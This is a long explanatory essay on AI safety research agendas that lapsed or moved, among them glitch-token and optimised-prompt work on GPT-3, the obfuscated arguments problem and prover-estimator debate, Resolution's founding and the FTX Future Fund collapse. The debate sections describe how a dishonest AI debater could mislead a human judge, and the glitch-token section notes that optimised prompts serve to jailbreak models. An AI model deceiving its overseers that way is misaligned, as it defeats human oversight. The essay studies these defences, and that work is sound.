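The withdrawal of a model is harder to undo than code rot. A determined reader could still run Lucid's notebooks at home after they broke on Colab, but only OpenAI can bring back davinci-instruct-beta. This kind of loss can happen even when the researcher still has funding and interest, as Watkins did with support from the Long-Term Future Fund.

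The notice period matters too. OpenAI announced the end of GPT-3 months in advance, so Watkins had time to make screen recordings and collect more data. He wrote 4,608 variants of his request for a text about " petertodd" and saved the five most probable next tokens for each. Willison complained in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* that the company had given only three days' notice before ending access to Codex, a programming model that researchers also used for other work.

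A sceptic can't use saved outputs to check whether somebody has reported a model's behaviour honestly. Watkins knew of at least one person online who had suggested that he and Rumbelow made up their results. In early 2023 that person could have tried the prompts. Anyone with the same doubt today has to rely on recordings and other people's accounts, such as a video in which the AI safety YouTuber Rob Miles reproduced one of the insults.

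### The prompt-generation method

The project's original aim attracted much less attention than the glitch tokens. Rumbelow wanted to find the input that makes a language model most likely to produce a chosen output. The idea came from feature visualization, the technique behind Lucid. Text is harder to work with than images because a program can change a pixel's brightness gradually but can only replace one token with another.

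Her solution was to adjust the embeddings instead of the words. In outline, the program starts with some embeddings e₁, …, eₙ and changes them in small steps to raise

P(target | e₁, …, eₙ) − λD,

where P is the probability of the target output, D measures how far the embeddings have drifted from those of real tokens, and λ sets how much the drift matters. The program also forces the embeddings back towards real tokens as it goes, so that the result is a prompt somebody could type.

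The prompts look like gibberish, but Rumbelow and Watkins hoped they would show what a model had learned. For example, the tokens that keep appearing across many runs for the target " girl" indicate what the model associates with the word. A developer could use this to spot unwanted associations. The method can also find inputs that force a bad output. One reader who rebuilt it changed a few words in a paragraph about COVID and made GPT-2 predict " 74" as the next token with a probability above 99.5%.

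That reader also pointed out that similar attacks dated back to at least 2019. Research on them has since grown quickly, mostly without reference to Rumbelow's version. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes a widely used algorithm from 2023, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which resembles the earlier method AutoPrompt. The usual goal of this research is to jailbreak a model, or get past its safety training.

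Other methods have superseded the prototype for finding harmful inputs, but its use for understanding models is less settled. Rumbelow stayed with the broader idea for a time. She wrote a post called *Why I'm Working On Model Agnostic Interpretability*, about methods that don't depend on a particular model's design, and said in a comment that she was considering a project after the programme and would need a couple of cofounders. She founded an interpretability company, Leap Labs, in 2023. Her departure from glitch tokens therefore looks like a choice to work on what had originally interested her.

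### Where Watkins took the work

Watkins continued this research for about two more years. The spelled-out replies made him wonder how GPT-3 could spell at all, since its input is tokens rather than letters. With Joseph Bloom, who later found a new maintainer for TransformerLens, he trained linear probes on GPT-J's embeddings. A linear probe multiplies each number in an embedding by a learned weight and sums the results to make a prediction. Their probes identified a token's first letter with over 97% accuracy.

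They also tested whether the model used this information. When they shifted the embedding of " broccoli" away from the direction for "B", GPT-J began to give a different first letter, although Watkins noted some qualifications. This result is more solid than most of the " petertodd" material because it includes an intervention and other researchers can repeat it on the same open model.

Interest in the original puzzle faded. The first post received 679 points and 206 comments on LessWrong. When Watkins returned to " petertodd" and " Leilan" in December 2024, using GPT-2 and GPT-J, the post received 12 points and one comment. The mentorship programme's page lists 18 citations for *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, which it credits to Watkins and to Rumbelow under the surname Cooper.

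Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the problem. One commenter on the original post was so impressed that they offered to look for funding if the pair had none.

### How much was lost

There is good reason to search new models for strange inputs, but the search doesn't require GPT-3, and researchers have continued it on newer models. People who regret the loss can point out that GPT-3's developers released it as a commercial product without knowing that ordinary-looking strings could make it insult a user or write about something else. A later reviewer of the original post argued that the cause seems obvious only in hindsight, and that other failures may be just as hard to foresee.

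It is harder to tell whether the content of the " petertodd" outputs meant anything. Watkins tentatively suggested that GPT-3 had learned something like Jungian archetypes, and that " petertodd" and " Leilan" happened to point towards two of them. His main evidence was that the themes stayed consistent over a very large number of outputs.

That consistency is weaker evidence than it looks. A token always gives the model the same list of numbers, called its embedding, so even a random embedding could produce a stable theme. Watkins also focused on " petertodd" because it gave the most striking reply, and among 133 glitch tokens one or two would probably seem meaningful by chance. The themes appeared in both davinci and davinci-instruct-beta, but OpenAI made the second from the first, so the two are not independent. In GPT-J, which was trained separately with the same token list, the nearest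 neighbours of " petertodd" are unremarkable.

The token may also have had a little training. If the name appeared a few times in GPT-3's training data, in heated arguments about cryptocurrency, the model could have associated the name with hostility without learning what it referred to. This would explain the dark themes fairly well, but not why text-davinci-003 kept writing about characters from a mobile game.

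Two experiments could have done much to settle the matter. One was to check which words the token's embedding in GPT-3 resembled. The other was to retrain the model from a different random start and see whether the same themes returned. Outsiders could do neither even when GPT-3 was available, because OpenAI had never released the embeddings. The shutdown ended prompting experiments, which had already produced many megabytes of text without giving an answer.

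The " petertodd" behaviour is therefore an orphaned finding, though the loss is probably small. A researcher could investigate it by adding a few hundred new tokens to a large open model, giving each a random embedding, and counting how many produce a consistent character or mood. If many do, " petertodd" needs no special explanation, but if hardly any do, Watkins was probably right that something more interesting was going on in GPT-3.

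## The obfuscated arguments problem in AI debate

The obfuscated arguments problem is a weakness in AI safety via debate, a proposed method for letting people judge answers they couldn't work out for themselves. Researchers at OpenAI published the problem in December 2020, and hardly anyone worked on it directly for the next four years. Watkins lost access to the models he was studying, but this problem doesn't depend on any particular model, so anyone could have kept working on it.

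### How debate is supposed to work

Suppose a company asks an AI system whether a change to a power station's control software is safe, and the software is too long for any engineer to read. The system might give the answer it has good grounds for, or it might give whichever answer sounds more convincing. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who were all at OpenAI, suggested training two copies of the system to argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. A debate could go like this:

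1. The first debater says the change is safe and gives four claims that together imply it.
2. The second debater picks the claim it considers weakest.
3. The first debater supports that claim with four smaller ones, and the second picks again.
4. After several rounds they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check, such as whether one line of code closes a valve. Whoever is right about that claim wins.

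After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, places where the debate could have ended, and the judge looks at only one. One is enough if the second debater knows where the flaw in the first debater's argument is and steers towards it. A debater who lies should then expect to lose, so honesty becomes the best strategy.

The 2018 paper gave this idea a mathematical basis by showing that a judge with limited time could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues later extended the result to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose answers have exponentially long proofs. Both results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real system has, but the researchers hoped that a trained model could use its intuitions to work through a huge argument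 without examining every part.

### The experiments with human debaters

In *Debate update*, Beth Barnes and Christiano described what happened when people took both roles. They ran the project at OpenAI with several collaborators and paid contractors. Participants debated physics questions, including one about icebergs and another about a ball on a string. Much of the work was finding ways a dishonest debater could win and changing the rules to prevent them.

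| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoiding precise answers and changing the subject | Debaters list explicit claims and objections, and the next round covers one of them |
| Making true claims that are misleading together | A debater can make the overall implication the subject of the next round |
| Making a vague statement and reinterpreting it later | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know how the debate continued |
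| Returning to the same question forever | Choosing the next subject costs a small part of the debater's score |
| Exaggerating a probability | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

In the last change, Barnes and Christiano scored debaters by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win went to whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater would win 98% of the time. Under the logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, when the claim is true, and loses about 5.3 when it is false, because ln(0.0001/0.02) ≈ −5.3. The average is 0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3 ≈ −0.09, so the dishonest debater loses on average by exaggerating.

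### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

After all these changes, the dishonest debater could still use one tactic, giving a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which. The honest debater can only reply that every step has a small chance of being wrong. That doesn't help the judge much, because a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a long argument that is entirely correct.

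Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one is wrong, and the judge has time to check ten chosen at random. The judge has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. The other 99% of the time, the judge sees ten correct steps, just as with a sound argument. A judge who initially thought there was a 50% chance of a flaw should still put it at 0.99/1.99, or 49.7%, after ten clean checks. To have a 90% chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 900 steps, so the debate would save very little work.

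Some long arguments can tolerate many wrong steps. If the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, ten random checks of a failed argument will find a wrong step at least 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough or robust enough for random checking to work. They believed many important decisions have no such argument behind them.

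One illustration of the problem uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge. It is the product of two large primes. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test that detects composite numbers without finding their factors, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X.

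At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If they could always tell, they could find the smaller factor by repeatedly halving the range it could be in. That factor is less than 2¹⁰²⁴, so about 1,024 halvings would be enough. Much of the world's encryption has relied on the difficulty of factoring numbers of this size. The dishonest debater can also insist that the honest debater's proof must contain a mistake too.

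Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because an honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. They were more worried about the physics questions they had been studying. For every one, it seemed possible to build a flawed argument that they couldn't tell apart from an honest one.

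The honest arguments were also long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them, and less than half of each argument took around 30 claims. The two sides hardly disagreed on the simplest claims. The largest difference was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably too much to ask of a person.

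This is suggestive evidence from a small group working on a few physics questions, and it doesn't measure how often such arguments would arise in other subjects. Irving and others had raised the general worry years earlier, pointing out that the best play in a debate might take too much computation. The experiments added evidence that a dishonest person debating in ordinary language can often create this situation on purpose.

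Barnes and Christiano therefore lowered their expectations. If the debaters can compute only what an efficient program can, the conclusions we can trust fall within a much smaller class called MA. MA contains questions whose answers have a short proof that an efficient checker can verify, if the checker may make random choices. Experts are often rightly 90% confident of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from years of seeing similar cases, and a debate can't easily turn that experience into claims a judge can assess.

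### Where Irving, Christiano and Barnes went

The group behind debate was already breaking up when the problem was published in December 2020. Irving had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019, and Barnes and Christiano thanked him in their write-up only for feedback and conversations. Christiano left in January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center to work on alignment theory. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Barnes had left by 2022, when she was leading a team at Christiano's center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and became the independent non-profit METR in 2023.

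Irving's later work stayed closest to debate. In 2023 he and two colleagues at DeepMind published a version of debate in which an honest debater with modest computing power can beat a far more powerful liar. The method works when the debaters have a step-by-step procedure for answering the question and can run it. This removes part of the burden on the honest debater, but it doesn't help an expert whose actual reasoning follows no such procedure.

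In December 2023 Irving left DeepMind to join what is now the UK AI Security Institute, and he started there the following April. He later recalled in *Reflections on AISI* that he had seen the move as giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because he believed that most of the useful research had to happen inside AI companies. He came to regard that as a mistake, and the first substantial reply to the obfuscated arguments problem came from the institute.

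### The debate experiments that missed the problem

Other researchers continued to study debate. In 2023 a team at Anthropic reported early experiments with language models as debaters. The following year Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran a large study in which two models debated questions about stories that only the models could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% without one.

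This is good evidence that debate can help a judge who knows less than the debaters. It provides little evidence about obfuscated arguments, because a single quotation from the story can often settle a reading question, and an honest debater who has read the story usually knows where to find it. To test the harder problem, researchers would need questions that take many dependent steps to answer, and on which even an expert debater can't immediately locate a mistake.

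### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025 Irving and his co-authors published prover-estimator debate, a protocol that changes the second debater's task. The first debater, Alice, is the prover, and the second, Bob, is the estimator.

1. Alice makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims that support it.
2. Bob gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and bets on whether it is too high or too low.
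4. She breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats.
5. When the claims are simple enough, a human judge gives the final probabilities.

The rewards grow by a fixed factor r in every round. With r = 10, the first four rounds are worth 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points, so the fourth is worth more than the first three together. Whenever r is at least 2, a round worth rᵏ outweighs all the earlier rounds combined, because they add up to (rᵏ − 1)/(r − 1), which is less than rᵏ. Bob can't keep lying forever, because the judge has the last word. If Alice is honest, she wins the round in which the truth comes out, and that round makes up for all her earlier losses.

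More importantly, Bob no longer has to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In the RSA-2048 example, suppose Alice claims that there is no factor below X and none above it, and each claim is equally likely to be the false one. Bob can assign each a probability of 50%. Alice doesn't know the factors either, so she can't bet profitably against him. Similarly, a code reviewer who receives one gigantic function can be fairly sure it contains bugs without being able to point to any, and its programmer may not know where they are either.

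Irving and his co-authors first proved that whatever dishonest strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reasonably efficient strategy that holds her average reward close to zero. The proof constructs Bob's probabilities through repeated small corrections. If Alice can predict that one of his probabilities is too low, the method raises it, and this continues until her bets do no better than chance.

The second result is that Alice benefits from being honest, but only if she has a stable argument. An argument is stable when small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims can't cause a large error in the probability of the main claim. Otherwise, Bob could deny a true claim while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim, and Alice couldn't expose a large error in any one of them.

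For example, if two arguments each have five independent supports, the main claim of one may hold only if all five are true, while the other needs any three.

| Probability of each support | Main claim if all five are needed | Main claim if any three are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.0% | 99.1% |
| 85% | 44.4% | 97.3% |

An error of five percentage points in each support grows to nearly 15 points in the first argument and shrinks to less than two in the second. Irving and his co-authors proved that a claim with enough independent evidence always has a stable argument. They used a majority-voting method that the mathematician John von Neumann devised for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. But an argument in which every step has to hold, such as an ordinary mathematical proof, isn't stable as it stands. A judge can also struggle to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent,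 since three witnesses may all have heard the story from the same person.

If Alice has no stable argument for a true answer, the protocol may not reward her for giving it, but she still gains nothing by lying. This failure is much safer than rewarding a convincing falsehood, though a system that often failed this way wouldn't be very useful.

Both results describe an equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy, but they don't guarantee that training would reach it. The proofs also assume that Alice and Bob have similar abilities and access to the same know-how, because a much stronger Alice could hide a flaw from Bob that she could find. Alice could also exploit systematic errors in human judgment. For example, if people always rated pleasant-sounding claims as more probable, she could choose her subclaims to take advantage of this. The designers had not yet worked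 out a practical way to train models with the protocol, and called this the biggest open question for experiments.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes, who was by then running METR, said she was really impressed by the new paper's mathematics. But she didn't think the paper should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break a question into parts. She also found its title a bit misleading, because it suggested that the protocol avoided the problem.

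Someone on the institute's side replied by asking which part Barnes doubted. Many people had understood the 2020 result to mean that a liar could win, and a proof that lying earns nothing gave them good reason to revise that view. Perhaps Barnes already knew that the real difficulty was rewarding honest arguments. Or perhaps she thought that Bob's strategy, though efficient in theory, would take too much computation in practice.

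Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a problem with rewarding honest arguments. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then ignore many true ones. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples she and Christiano had published.

The 2020 text supports her. It describes the problem as telling honest arguments apart from dishonest ones, and its honest physics arguments are the kind that the stability condition leaves out. Irving and his co-authors had already acknowledged that they hadn't settled whether most questions have stable arguments. Still, the protocol was real progress, because it replaced a rather vague worry with a question that people can investigate, namely how often a true answer has enough independent support.

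Barnes saw some reason for optimism because she thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. If so, the physics debates made honest arguments look more fragile than they need to be. As a reason for pessimism, she cited Christiano's example of translation. A model might learn to translate a language from raw text without human help, and translate a sentence correctly without having any argument for its translation that a person could follow.

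They agreed that the next step should include experiments. The institute's researchers thought most studies since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question and reach the right answer very reliably. She thought this would be more informative than a large study in which debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin, because researchers running a large study have to use cheap, shallow questions.

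One proposal was to have debaters argue over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could offer a correct but unusual proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. It is not obvious what would count as independent evidence of naturalness, so the question is a demanding test of the stability condition.

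### Why it took more than four years

The departures explain part of the delay. Within about two years of the problem's publication, none of the three people who knew it best was still at OpenAI, and two had moved on to other subjects. Irving later had a team at a government institute that was willing to fund theory, and a new protocol followed about fourteen months after he started there. But he had also been free to work on debate at DeepMind, and plenty of other people were running debate experiments, so a lack of people can't be the whole explanation.

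The finding itself probably discouraged work on it, and there is direct evidence that it discouraged its discoverers, Barnes and Christiano. They wrote that they had no fix and saw two ways forward: find a limited class of arguments in which debaters can reliably spot flaws, or find a way to trust what a model has learned without checking it through debate. They were already thinking about the second, and they thought machine learning experiments or theory would probably teach them more than further debates between people. Christiano's later work at his own center fits the second approach, since it was largely about information that a model has learned but its answers might not reveal. It is harder to show that the finding discouraged anyone else. The teams at Anthropic and elsewhere evidently still thought debate was worth studying.

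Weak models explain the missing experiments better than the missing theory. In 2020 a language model could not have defended a 30-claim physics argument against a capable opponent, so a realistic test had to use people, which was slow and expensive. By 2024 models could debate well enough to help human judges, but researchers mostly gave them questions too easy to reveal the problem. Prover-estimator debate is a set of mathematical results, and proving them did not require a better language model.

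Work on the problem most likely lapsed because the finding led its discoverers to change direction, their departures then left nobody whose job was to continue it, and models before about 2023 were too weak to give experimenters much reason to take it up. The people involved mostly chose this deliberately, though none of them formally retired the problem. Barnes still took responsibility for it in 2025, so it was not fully orphaned.

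### Resolution and its $160 million

Less than a year after publishing the new protocol, Irving was preparing to leave the institute. He wrote in 2026 that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, would remain an adviser, and would start a new alignment non-profit. The non-profit launched as Sequent and soon changed its name to Resolution. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, from the institute's alignment team, joined him as founders.

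The other four founders came from Timaeus, a small non-profit that studies how neural networks change during training. They were Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden, Marco Cozzi and Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in mathematics to do this work. More researchers from both groups followed. Resolution plans to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

Resolution initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. According to its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it got $108 million outright and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs. The full $160 million equals 40% of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025, and is about 6,000 times the size of an average Manifund grant. Only six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmation. The grant gives the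 new organisation a long runway, but Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, so it is very exposed to one donor's decisions.

Resolution's main argument for being large is that partial successes in different areas can fill each other's gaps. For example, Timaeus's theory might identify when and where to intervene in a model's training, but not what behaviour to aim for. Debate might provide that guidance, but it is useless if training never reaches the safe equilibrium. A theory of learning could help check whether it does. If separate organisations exchanged ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrived in a few years, they would have few chances to combine their work.

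The other reasons are practical. Resolution wants AI models to do much of its research, which requires a lot of paid model use. AI companies may also refuse to share their newest models with groups that lack strong security. A team of three can't realistically pay for that security, but one organisation can spread the cost over many projects.

Resolution plans to keep the advantages of small teams by giving a handful of research directors substantial autonomy over their areas, including culture and hiring. All of them report to Irving. This could protect an agenda from some of the accidents in the earlier cases, because if a director left, there would still be colleagues nearby and a budget that didn't depend on one person's stipend. It would offer less protection against a bad decision by the leadership or the loss of Irving himself.

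The case for combining these fields is plausible but mostly untested. Resolution's best evidence is that the two founding groups had already worked well together, which also shows that separate organisations can collaborate. The case for sharing security and computing is stronger, because those costs are large and don't depend much on the research topic.

Resolution admits that it could make things harder for others. A shortage of experienced researchers who can help found new teams already limits how much money funders can usefully spend, and Resolution may be recruiting the same people. At launch, it also didn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, so it may take senior researchers away from places where they would have trained newcomers. Its proposed remedies include publishing openly, supporting smaller groups when they apply to funders, and possibly making grants itself.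 The Coefficient Giving grant includes a small budget for this, and Resolution plans to spend part of it on shared infrastructure it depends on. A library such as TransformerLens seems an obvious candidate.

The first large group to join Resolution afterwards was a team formed by Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni to continue agent foundations, the theoretical study of minds and goals that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used to pursue. The 2024 shallow review had listed that institute's group in its "graveyard". Resolution has given the agenda a new home, but it has also gathered five experienced people in one place. The team plans to take on interns and junior researchers later, which would ease the mentoring problem a little.

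In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen openly described the team's reservations. He worried that automating alignment research could also speed up AI in general, though his best guess was that Resolution would avoid that kind of work. He stressed that joining did not mean endorsing everything else the organisation does. He also considers slowing the race to superintelligence generally more important than technical safety research, including his own.

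### The teams left behind

Alignment work at the UK AI Security Institute continued after its founders left. The institute's job board lists an opening on its Alignment team to lead work on the risks of AI agents, and another on an Alignment Red Team, which looks for faults by attacking systems. The institute also invites expressions of interest from research directors, and Irving publicly encouraged people to apply for his old job. None of these openings mentions debate. The institute may well keep a strong alignment programme while most of its expertise in prover-estimator debate moves to Berkeley, where Resolution has its main office. The alignment team had also run the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme that funds outside researchers, so the departures could affect people beyond the institute.

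Studies of other sciences have found that losing a leader can hurt former collaborators while making room for newcomers, and either could happen here. Irving remains available as an adviser, which should make this handover easier than the one at OpenAI.

Timaeus lost its head of research and three other senior people, and seems to have largely merged into Resolution. It still has a Hugging Face account under its own name, where a researcher posted several experimental language models within a few days. It is unclear whether that was before or after the move.

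Timaeus also left a software library, devinterp, that other researchers use. Its best-known function estimates the local learning coefficient, λ, a measure of how complicated a network's solution is. The coefficient is defined using the region of weight settings that are close to the trained ones and raise the network's error by no more than ε. The volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller. Halving ε halves the volume if λ is 1 but removes 99.9% of it if λ is 10, so a network with the higher coefficient depends on much more precise settings.

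Nobody can measure that volume directly in a large network. The library instead takes many small, partly random steps around the trained weights w* and calculates

λ̂ = nβ(average of L(w) − L(w*)),

where L is the network's error, w is a setting visited along the way, and nβ is a number that controls how far the steps wander. With nβ = 30 and an average error 0.2 higher than at w*, the estimate is 6.

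On the page for version 1.2.0 of *DevInterp*, van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) told users not to expect things to work on the first attempt and called the estimates "more of an art than a science". Version 2.0 (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026) is a rewrite that Timaeus adapted from its internal code. It has ten authors, including all four from the older version. It can select individual parts of more than 85 types of model from Hugging Face, and it also works with TransformerLens.

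The rewrite will make older studies somewhat harder to rerun. The functions have new names and different input and output formats. Version 2 is also designed for language models that predict the next token, so a researcher who used version 1 on another kind of network may have to write extra code or keep the old version. The developers supply a guide to the changes, which Lucid's users did not get.

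Two of the ten authors, Hoogland and van Wingerden, are founders of Resolution. It isn't clear who has maintained the library since they moved, or whether Resolution has taken responsibility for it. The library is in good technical shape, with a recent release and several people who know the code. Resolution has reasons to keep it working, since much of Timaeus's research depends on these measurements, and a maintainer's salary would be a tiny part of Resolution's budget. The public library began as a copy of internal code, so the main risk is that Resolution's researchers go back to improving a private version and stop maintaining the public one.

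## The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

By September 2022 the FTX Future Fund had awarded $160 million to hundreds of projects, the same amount that Resolution received from a single donor. Two months later the fund stopped paying. This was probably the largest sudden loss of grants that AI safety has had. The quality of the grantees' work had not changed, so the case isolates the effect of losing funding fairly well.

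### Who received the fund's AI grants

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The FTX Future Fund aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give at least $100 million in 2022 and could in principle give up to $1 billion, according to its *Announcing the Future Fund*. Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September.

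The fund's own breakdown from the middle of that year covers 262 grants and investments.

| Who chose the grant | All areas | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside regrantors and recommenders | 168 grants, $31 million | 60 grants, $11 million |
| Staff, from an open call | 69 grants, $27 million | 15 grants, $5 million |
| Staff, on their own initiative | 25 grants, $73 million | 1 grant, $5 million |
| Total (rounded) | 262 grants, $132 million | 76 grants, $20 million |

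AI accounted for 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* later estimated that $30 million was earmarked for AI safety, which would be 19% of the September total. It also lists $500 million from FTX for Anthropic, but that was an investment in the company rather than a grant from the fund.

Most of the AI grants came through regrantors. The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. This suited small teams, which could get money from somebody who already knew their work. Regrantors made 168 grants across all areas, 110 of them for less than $50,000. The open call was much more selective, funding 69 of over 1,700 applications.

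### Promised money that never arrived

In early November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange couldn't pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The fund's team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, had resigned just before the filing. Their resignation letter said that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that funded them. They thought the fund would probably be unable to honour many committed grants. They offered to answer grantees' questions, but only in a personal capacity, so grantees had no one left at the fund who could make a decision.

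The founder of Altruistic Agency, which gave free technical support to non-profits, learned on 9 November that payouts had stopped. In a six-month pilot he had helped about 45 organisations and individuals, and he estimated it had saved the organisations at least 900 hours. One of his clients turned out to be a regrantor and encouraged him to apply for money to hire a developer and an operations director. He had planned all of 2023 around that grant. Without it, he had to go back to fundraising, partly to pay his own living costs.

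He hadn't received the money earlier because he was waiting for the Belgian authorities to approve his new foundation. Because of the delay, he never got the grant, but nobody could ask him to pay anything back either, and he concluded that he had "dodged a bullet".

A large organisation can absorb this kind of loss more easily than a team of two on a nine-month grant, which usually has no other resources. Another foundation linked to FTX put on hold payments that the news organisation ProPublica was expecting in April 2023 and April 2024. ProPublica's leaders told staff that they would use other resources to continue the work.

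### Money that might have to go back

Grantees who had already been paid risked a clawback, a demand to return money that a company gave away before it went bankrupt. In a US bankruptcy, the people who manage the company's remaining assets (the estate) can sue to recover payments from the two years before the filing if the company was already insolvent and got nothing of comparable value in return. A donor doesn't get comparable value from a grant, and the Future Fund had made all its grants in the nine months before the filing.

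Suppose a researcher received $60,000, has spent $40,000 on rent and food, and thinks there is a 10% chance of a claim for the full amount. The expected loss is $6,000, but if the claim comes, the researcher will owe $60,000 and have at most $20,000. The cautious choice is to leave the $20,000 unspent until the risk has passed, which ends the project even if nobody sues.

The risk was real for larger recipients. In November 2023 the estate reached a deal to recover $22.5 million in charitable donations, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*. It also looked into $6.5 million in FTX payments to the non-profit Center for AI Safety, as reported in Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade*. Pursuing a grant that covered one person's salary might well have cost the estate more in legal fees than it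 could recover, but a grantee couldn't count on that.

The estate's deadline for filing claims passed in November 2024. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, this should protect most recipients, except those the estate had already sued or who had agreed to extend the deadline. The uncertainty therefore lasted two years, longer than most small grants, and it may last longer abroad. One grantee in New Zealand replied that he wouldn't be totally certain until a six-year limit there ran out, though he doubted that FTX's lawyers would pursue a grant of his size.

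### Too many applicants for the remaining donors

The collapse also hurt projects that had never applied to FTX. Suppose a donor can afford 50 grants and receives 100 equally good applications, so half succeed. If another donor fails and 50 of its grantees apply as well, only a third succeed. The first donor would otherwise have funded some of the rejected projects.

Within days of the collapse, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, said it would have to choose among many more projects, so it would fund a lower percentage of them and might give less to some it had previously supported. Its own available money had also fallen over the year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped. It paused most new commitments in AI risk and two related areas for what it hoped would be about a month, though it honoured existing commitments and still considered urgent requests. It expected to fund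 many of the waiting applicants within three months, but a team with six weeks of funding left could run out of money before then.

Readers disagreed about whether Open Philanthropy should raise its standard. One argued that the Future Fund's staff had already chosen these projects with a lot of judgement, so Open Philanthropy could ask them to name their best grants and start with those. Another objected that FTX's approval didn't prove a project was worth funding, and suggested three-month exit grants so that people could leave weaker projects without hardship. Both proposals were sensible and would have worked well together. Raising the standard in a hurry is likely to cut some good work along with the weak, without leaving a record of which projects were good.

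### The emergency grants

The quickest and smallest offer of help came on 13 November, when Woods, Spartz and Spartz (2022), in *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*, offered Future Fund grantees bridge grants of less than $10,000. The application form took under ten minutes. The money came from their own pockets and other individual donors, and they warned that the budget was small.

Jaan Tallinn doubled the budgets for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rapid grants. The extra money apparently came from the next main round and did not increase the total. Only charities and projects hosted by charities could apply, so most individual researchers were ineligible.

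Open Philanthropy had far more money than either. It invited applications from grantees who had never received their FTX money, and also considered those who had received it but wanted to set it aside for creditors. Applicants had to work on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy applied its usual standard, which was rising, but took the benefits of continuity into account. It expected to reject some applicants, possibly a sizeable fraction.

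One reader suggested that Open Philanthropy could promise to cover any clawbacks instead of replacing everybody's grant. Grantees could then go on spending what they had, and the promise would cost much less if few claims came. Another reader pointed out that a guarantee could attract the lawsuits it was meant to cover, because creditors have little reason to sue a penniless student unless a rich backer will pay. Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer guarantees.

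Open Philanthropy says it eventually recommended $753,162 for individual grantees who needed to change careers. This figure excludes its grants to affected organisations. At $30,000 per person, the money would have supported about 25 people.

Replacing the smallest grants would not have cost much, since the Future Fund's 119 grants below $50,000, across all areas, totaled only about $2 million. Assessing that many applications in a few weeks was probably harder, because donors had few staff and each grant needed its own decision.

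### The Long-Term Future Fund's shortfall in 2023

The Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious place for researchers who had lost their funding to apply, but it was far too small to replace the Future Fund. It granted about $6.67 million in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)*, a secondary source. The Future Fund had given three times as much to AI alone in about four months.

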